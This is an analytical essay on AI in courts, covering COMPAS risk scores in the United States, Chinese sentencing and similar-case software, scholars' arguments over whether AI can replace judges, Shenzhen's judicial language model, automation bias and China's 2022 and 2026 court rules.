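Theos, drawing on reports from as late as 2025, writes that risk assessment is still the main use of AI in American judges' decisions. Courts in several states use COMPAS, software whose internal workings remain secret, but judges still make the decisions. Theos cites an estimate that COMPAS costs about $68,000 in the first year and $19,000 a year after that, which is cheap for a court budget.

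The evidence has changed less than one might expect. On accuracy, Theos relies on 2020 research and concludes that such tools predict reoffending about as well as people do. On racial bias, the source is still ProPublica's 2016 work. The Wisconsin court had expected better data and better tools "in the coming months and years", and wanted its warnings updated as they arrived. The enormous improvements in modern AI since then are not evidence about COMPAS, which is a much simpler kind of program.

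### Are these the same task?

Zuo compares foreign risk scores with Chinese similar-case systems. Risk scores predict what a person will do, while similar-case systems help a judge decide what should happen to that person under the law. Researchers can check a risk score by counting arrests over the next two years, though arrests are an imperfect measure. No later event can show that 13 months was the right sentence for a theft. The foreign tools may be ahead partly because their task is easier.

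The Katz model is the closest foreign match for China's outcome-oriented software, since both concern what courts decide, but Zuo doesn't report any court using it. Among the tools in use, Shanghai's sentencing suggestions and the deviation warnings bore directly on the prison term, while the Wisconsin court prohibited judges from using COMPAS to set the severity of a sentence. By the 2021 article's test of influence on sentencing, COMPAS is also fairly weak when used as that court permits.

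The comparison makes more sense as a claim about influence than about technology. Chinese similar-case software used neural networks, which are more sophisticated than a weighted questionnaire, but judges in city C worked around it. American judges saw risk scores when deciding whether to release people. By 2016, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk assessment when sentencing, and Arizona required one in the reports for every case eligible for probation. Zuo wrote in 2019 that Chinese courts had basically no working tools for predicting rulings, and he describes nothing like a legal duty for their judges to consult a score.

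Even so, Loomis is a poor example of that influence, because the sentence was upheld on the finding that the score had hardly mattered. Bail decisions are a better example. When Loomis's judge rejected the request for a new hearing, he contrasted the case with bail decisions, where he said risk scores may carry substantial weight. A bail judge has little time and mainly wants to know what the defendant will do next, which is what a risk score is meant to predict.

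## Can AI replace a judge? Zuo's answer and what has happened since

In 2021, Zuo's answer, based on the comparison, was in effect "not yet". According to Li Ting's summary, Zuo accepted that AI might help courts out of their difficulties but found that Chinese AI did not yet have a substantive role in sentencing or the other key steps.

Li Ting quotes the end of Zuo's argument, that the final product would be "not an AI judge with practical reason" but a "trained" one. Li Ting then adds, outside the quotation, that such a judge cannot achieve substantive justice, meaning a result that is fair in the particular case as well as correct under the rules. This addition is broader than Zuo's claim and could easily be mistaken for it. Zuo's quoted words criticise what Chinese developers were building, while Li Ting comes closer to describing a limit on machines in general.

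Most of Zuo's answer could go out of date, because courts can start using software in the key steps of a case and developers can replace a handmade knowledge graph. The point about practical reason may not. Better software might have practical reason if the earlier software lacked it only because its makers gave it nothing but rules, but no software will have it if it requires living a human life among other people. The quoted words allow either reading, though Zuo's complaint about the lack of statistical work favours the first.

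### The case for machine judges

Optimists argue that software applies the same standard at any time of the week and has no personal ties to the parties. Ma Changshan describes a further advantage, though he doesn't think it settles the matter. A model trained on hundreds of thousands of cases draws on more experience than one judge gains in a career, and the mistakes of individual judges may cancel out. If one judge's sentence is two months too long and another's is two months too short, the average is right, but averaging doesn't remove a bias that both judges share.

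Wang Wenyu (2022), in *The Possible Space, Inherent Limit and Prospect of Judicial Artificial Intelligence*, accepts AI's advantages in consistency and neutrality but not the full replacement of judges. He proposes giving simple cases and routine work to AI and leaving hard cases to human judges. Li Ting similarly suggests giving software more autonomy where the facts are clear and the parties disagree about little. Giving AI the simple cases is the most realistic route to an AI judge in the strict sense. But someone has to decide that a case is simple before anyone has examined it closely, and an ordinary loan dispute may contain an unusual defence.

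### Objections that better software might not remove

Lei Lei's objection is the most general. Li Ting reports his view that justice in an individual case depends on empathy with the people involved, which nobody can write down as a clear set of rules. In *Is There Still Room for the Application of Legal Methodology*, Lei (2025) extends the criticism to language models, which learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it. Judicial AI predicts or generates new data from statistical patterns in past judgments, and Lei argues that processing this information differs from judging, and computation from reasoning.

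The second half of that argument is weaker than it looks. Ma notes that human thought can also be described as a kind of computation, so describing the mechanism doesn't show that no reasoning is going on. Lei argues more convincingly that judging means giving reasons, and that a correct prediction is no substitute for this. He also says that algorithms handle fact-finding badly because of their present cognitive limits, but that objection could stop applying if algorithms improve.

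Ma concentrates on hard cases, such as that of Liao Dan, whose wife had kidney failure. Liao forged a hospital's payment stamp and over four years obtained more than 170,000 yuan's worth of treatment without paying. In December 2012 a Beijing court convicted him of fraud but suspended his three-year prison sentence. The legal rule was clear enough, but it was difficult to decide how much mercy he deserved. Ma argues that software could not calculate this because there is no fixed ranking of values.

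This doesn't prove that software must do worse than a judge, who has no fixed ranking either. Ma's argument about appeals is stronger. China has four levels of court, and if all four use the same algorithm, an appeal will probably repeat the original mistake. If they use different ones, someone has to make sure they are equally good. A human judge's error usually affects one case, whereas an error in shared software affects every case of that type. Ma concludes that even much better AI should remain an assistant.

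Ji Weidong objects to computer sentencing, but he took one argument for it seriously. His example is Shandong province, where the Zichuan District Court and other local courts began using an expert system, software that applies rules written by specialists, in 2006. The Zichuan court's president defended the system on the grounds that rural judges were often poorly qualified and abused their discretion. Ji shared that concern. He had written in 1993 that China's old criminal codes left judges so little choice that the drafters might have invented sentencing software if they had had computers.

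The Shandong experiment also complicates Zuo's finding of "no substantive role". Fifteen years before his article, some Chinese courts were already using rule-based software, the kind he criticised, in sentencing. Ji doesn't say how many sentences the software changed, so Zuo's finding may still have been right for the country as a whole.

Ji welcomed software that saves judges from searching and from overlooking things, but expected "endless trouble" if courts required judges to base their decisions on it. Some of his reasons were practical, such as China's incomplete legal databases, while others concerned judicial power itself. Courts make the final decision in a dispute, and Ji thought they should reach it through open debate between the parties. In his article on legal argumentation, he worried that algorithms would fix in advance which questions the parties could argue about. He also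 thought that software lacked common sense and did not connect words to the things they stand for. Ji allowed that richer data might make the software much more capable, but he still wanted legal experts to supervise it.

### The Supreme People's Court's rule of 2022

In its December 2022 opinions on the use of AI in the courts, the Supreme People's Court ruled that AI may not replace the judge "no matter what level the technology reaches". AI output may serve only as a reference, and judges make the decisions and bear the responsibility. The court also set a target of a fairly complete system of judicial AI by 2025, and one that assists at every stage of the process by 2030.

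So the official answer to Zuo's question became "no", for reasons of authority. Even a program more accurate than every judge in China would be barred from deciding a case.

However, the rule allows AI output as a reference for managing and supervising trials as well as for judging. Deviation warnings are a management tool, so the rule appears to allow software that reports an unusual sentence to a judge's superiors.

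### Shenzhen's language model

The biggest change since 2021 came from Shenzhen, where the Intermediate People's Court began working with an AI company in 2023 on a language model for judges. *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026) ("AI takes part in over 600,000 Shenzhen cases: how can judicial fairness be protected?"), an interview in the Chinese financial news outlet 第一财经 with Liu Zhuang, a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong, describes how it works. The court assigned 11 judges to the project full time, in a role like a product manager's.

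The developers started with a general Chinese model and trained it further on statutes, judicial interpretations, published judgments, legal scholarship and answers to judges' questions. It was about the size of GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, and they have upgraded it several times since. The system went live on 28 June 2024 for civil and commercial cases, and now also covers criminal and administrative cases.

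It has three main functions:

- Before the hearing, it reads the claim, the defence and the evidence, summarises the facts and lists the points in dispute.
- For the hearing, it suggests questions that the judge could ask. The court thinks this is most useful to inexperienced judges.
- After the judge has reached a provisional decision, it drafts the reasons for the judgment, which the judge then revises.

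In 2026 the court added an agent that plans its own steps to answer a judge's questions about the file.

Liu and Li (2025), in *How do judges use large language models?*, call this arguably the first systematic use of a language model by a court to write judicial opinions. They expect the order of work to last, with the judge deciding first, the model drafting reasons and the judge revising them. Liu told 第一财经 that this order would last at least ten years, partly because AI cannot yet determine facts and partly because responsibility must rest with a judge. The second reason is much more likely to remain true than the first, because the models are improving quickly.

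By Zuo's test, this software has moved much closer to the decision. Giving reasons is a central part of judging, and the list of disputed points shapes the case before the judge decides anything. The software's role in sentencing is less clear, since it handles criminal cases but none of its three functions recommends a sentence.

The main published measure of success is the number of cases. By June 2026 the system had "deeply empowered" more than 600,000 cases, a phrase that could cover anything from a full draft of the reasons to a summary the judge barely read. 第一财经 does not report an error rate, the share of drafts that judges substantially rewrote, or a comparison of appeals before and after the launch, any of which would measure quality better.

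Liu considers the risk of invented law extremely low, because the system looks up statutes in an authoritative database and Chinese judgments don't rely on precedents in their reasoning. He says many judges' experience supports this. But a false statute is one of the easier mistakes to catch, and the database doesn't help if the model misreads a bank record or leaves out a witness.

Liu visited about 20 judges and developers in the system's first months. Many judges resisted the system at first, but most changed their minds after trying it. One who handled complex company cases valued it because it did not forget details. Others found it weak on the most complex cases, and judges who dealt with small loans had little use for it because those cases need little reasoning. That counts against the proposal to give AI the simple cases, at least as a way of saving judges' time on reasoning.

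Other courts have followed. In *科技企业参与人工智能司法应用及其规制* ("Technology companies' participation in judicial AI and its regulation"), Zheng Xi (2025) reports that a district court in Zhuhai launched a platform with its own language model in September 2024. Zheng argues that technology companies now in substance take part in judging, as well as being suppliers. The Supreme People's Court has built Shenzhen's functions into its national case-handling platform, with a pilot in 23 courts before a general rollout.

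The international comparison has also changed since 2021, when Zuo placed China behind other countries. Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025) describe China's adoption of court AI as far-reaching, with software that drafts judgments. They call the American approach cautious and fragmented, and attribute this partly to early experience with risk-assessment tools.

The public is less enthusiastic. In a 2025 survey that 第一财经 cites, fewer than a fifth of Chinese internet users were willing to trust language models in the justice system. Zhang and Xu (2025) call the general problem "consistency-acceptability divergence", a gap between how consistent the models are and how far society accepts them.

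### Is a language model still a "trained" judge?

Part of Zuo's objection no longer applies. The Shenzhen model was trained on judgments as well as legal texts, so nobody had to specify every link by hand. It should also handle unusual wording better. A model trained on ordinary language would probably recognise that a suspect who ran to the police station after his sister scolded him had turned himself in.

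But a language model isn't the empirical model Zuo wanted either. The regression in the phone theft example estimated that parents received two months less, a figure a researcher could inspect and dispute. A language model is more "trained", in the engineers' sense, than the systems Zuo criticised, but it learns which text is likely to follow other text and doesn't provide a table showing how much each circumstance counts. Its training text mixes what the law says with what judges wrote, and published judgments still leave out the judges' private deliberations.

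It is harder to say whether a language model has practical reason. In the frozen embryo case, it could write a thoughtful opinion in favour of the parents, and probably an equally fluent one against them. In the Shenzhen arrangement, it would write the opinion for whichever outcome the judge had chosen.

*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), an American critique of using language models to interpret law, argues that persuasive legal prose doesn't prove that principled reasoning produced it. The article contrasts legal interpretation with computer code, which people value for what it does. On this view, the reasons given in a judgment need to be the ones that led to the result. Human judges may also decide by instinct and find their reasons later, so the contrast between judges and language models is less sharp than the critique suggests. Still, a judge who has to write out the reasons may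 discover that they don't support the result.

Zuo's objection therefore still applies, but in a different form. His "trained" judge would have been stuck on a case its rules didn't cover. A language model can nearly always produce a plausible answer, which makes its failures harder to notice.

### When the judge follows the draft

Automation bias is the tendency to check a machine's output less carefully because it comes from a machine. Chen Bing and Xu Qidi (2026), in *人工智能司法应用须守住人本底线* ("Judicial AI must keep to a human-centred bottom line"), apply the idea to judges who receive a suggested sentencing range, a ranked list of similar cases or a risk warning. They warn that human control could shrink to signing the machine's conclusion.

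In an invented loan case, a lender sues for 100,000 yuan. The borrower says he has repaid 30,000 in cash and mentions, late in a long statement, that he signed the contract under threat. The model lists the cash payment as the point in dispute and misses the threat. Its suggested questions are all about the cash. The judge asks them, finds no proof of payment and decides for the lender, and the model then drafts clear reasons. The judge made the decision and may have corrected every sentence of the draft, but never considered the borrower's best defence.

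Having the judge decide first gives some protection, because the model does not propose the outcome. But it also creates a risk that Liu and other researchers call an "echo of bias". The model selects information and arguments that support the judge's first view, so a mistaken judge may become more confident. Better writing by the model could strengthen this effect. Liu stresses that there isn't yet enough evidence for it. Researchers could test for it by comparing how often judges change their provisional decisions when they write the reasons themselves and when the model writes them.

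Chen and Xu think we should ask where an AI system affects a decision and how a party can challenge it, rather than whether machines can replace people. Their proposals include keeping records of the AI's output and the human review, letting the parties object, and forbidding courts to treat the output as the sole or decisive basis for a judgment. The last rule resembles the limit Wisconsin placed on COMPAS. Like that limit, it would be hard to enforce because nobody can easily tell how much a judge relied on the output.

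### New rules in 2026

Zhang Jun told the national legislature in March 2026 that only judges can bear judicial responsibility. He also said that these systems must be developed steadily and prudently, Caixin reported. By November his court was drafting rules specifically for AI-assisted trials, and it held two meetings to discuss them. Zuo and Li Xueyao, Liu's co-author on the Shenzhen study, both spoke at the consultation.

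The Supreme People's Court's *法官主导、技术辅助、提质增效* (2026) ("Judges lead, technology assists, quality and efficiency improve") quotes remarks from the meetings without saying who made them, so it doesn't show what Zuo thinks now. One of the legislators, scholars and lawyers who spoke wanted the court to consult more front-line judges. Another raised the training of young judges, who will now learn the job with AI drafting for them. A third asked for wording that leaves room for future uses of AI.

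According to the court, the participants agreed that judges must lead and that quality must come before speed. They also agreed that courts should run the software inside their own network and must not rush for publicity or to be first. The court's account doesn't mention a limit on how much of a judgment AI may draft, or a right for the parties to know when AI has drafted any of it.

Officials from other state bodies suggested a separate chapter on prohibitions, and testing before, during and after use. One also wanted the rules to distinguish generative AI from big-data AI. That distinction would matter for sentencing, because a judge faces different pressures from a model that drafts reasons than from a program that flags an unusual prison term.
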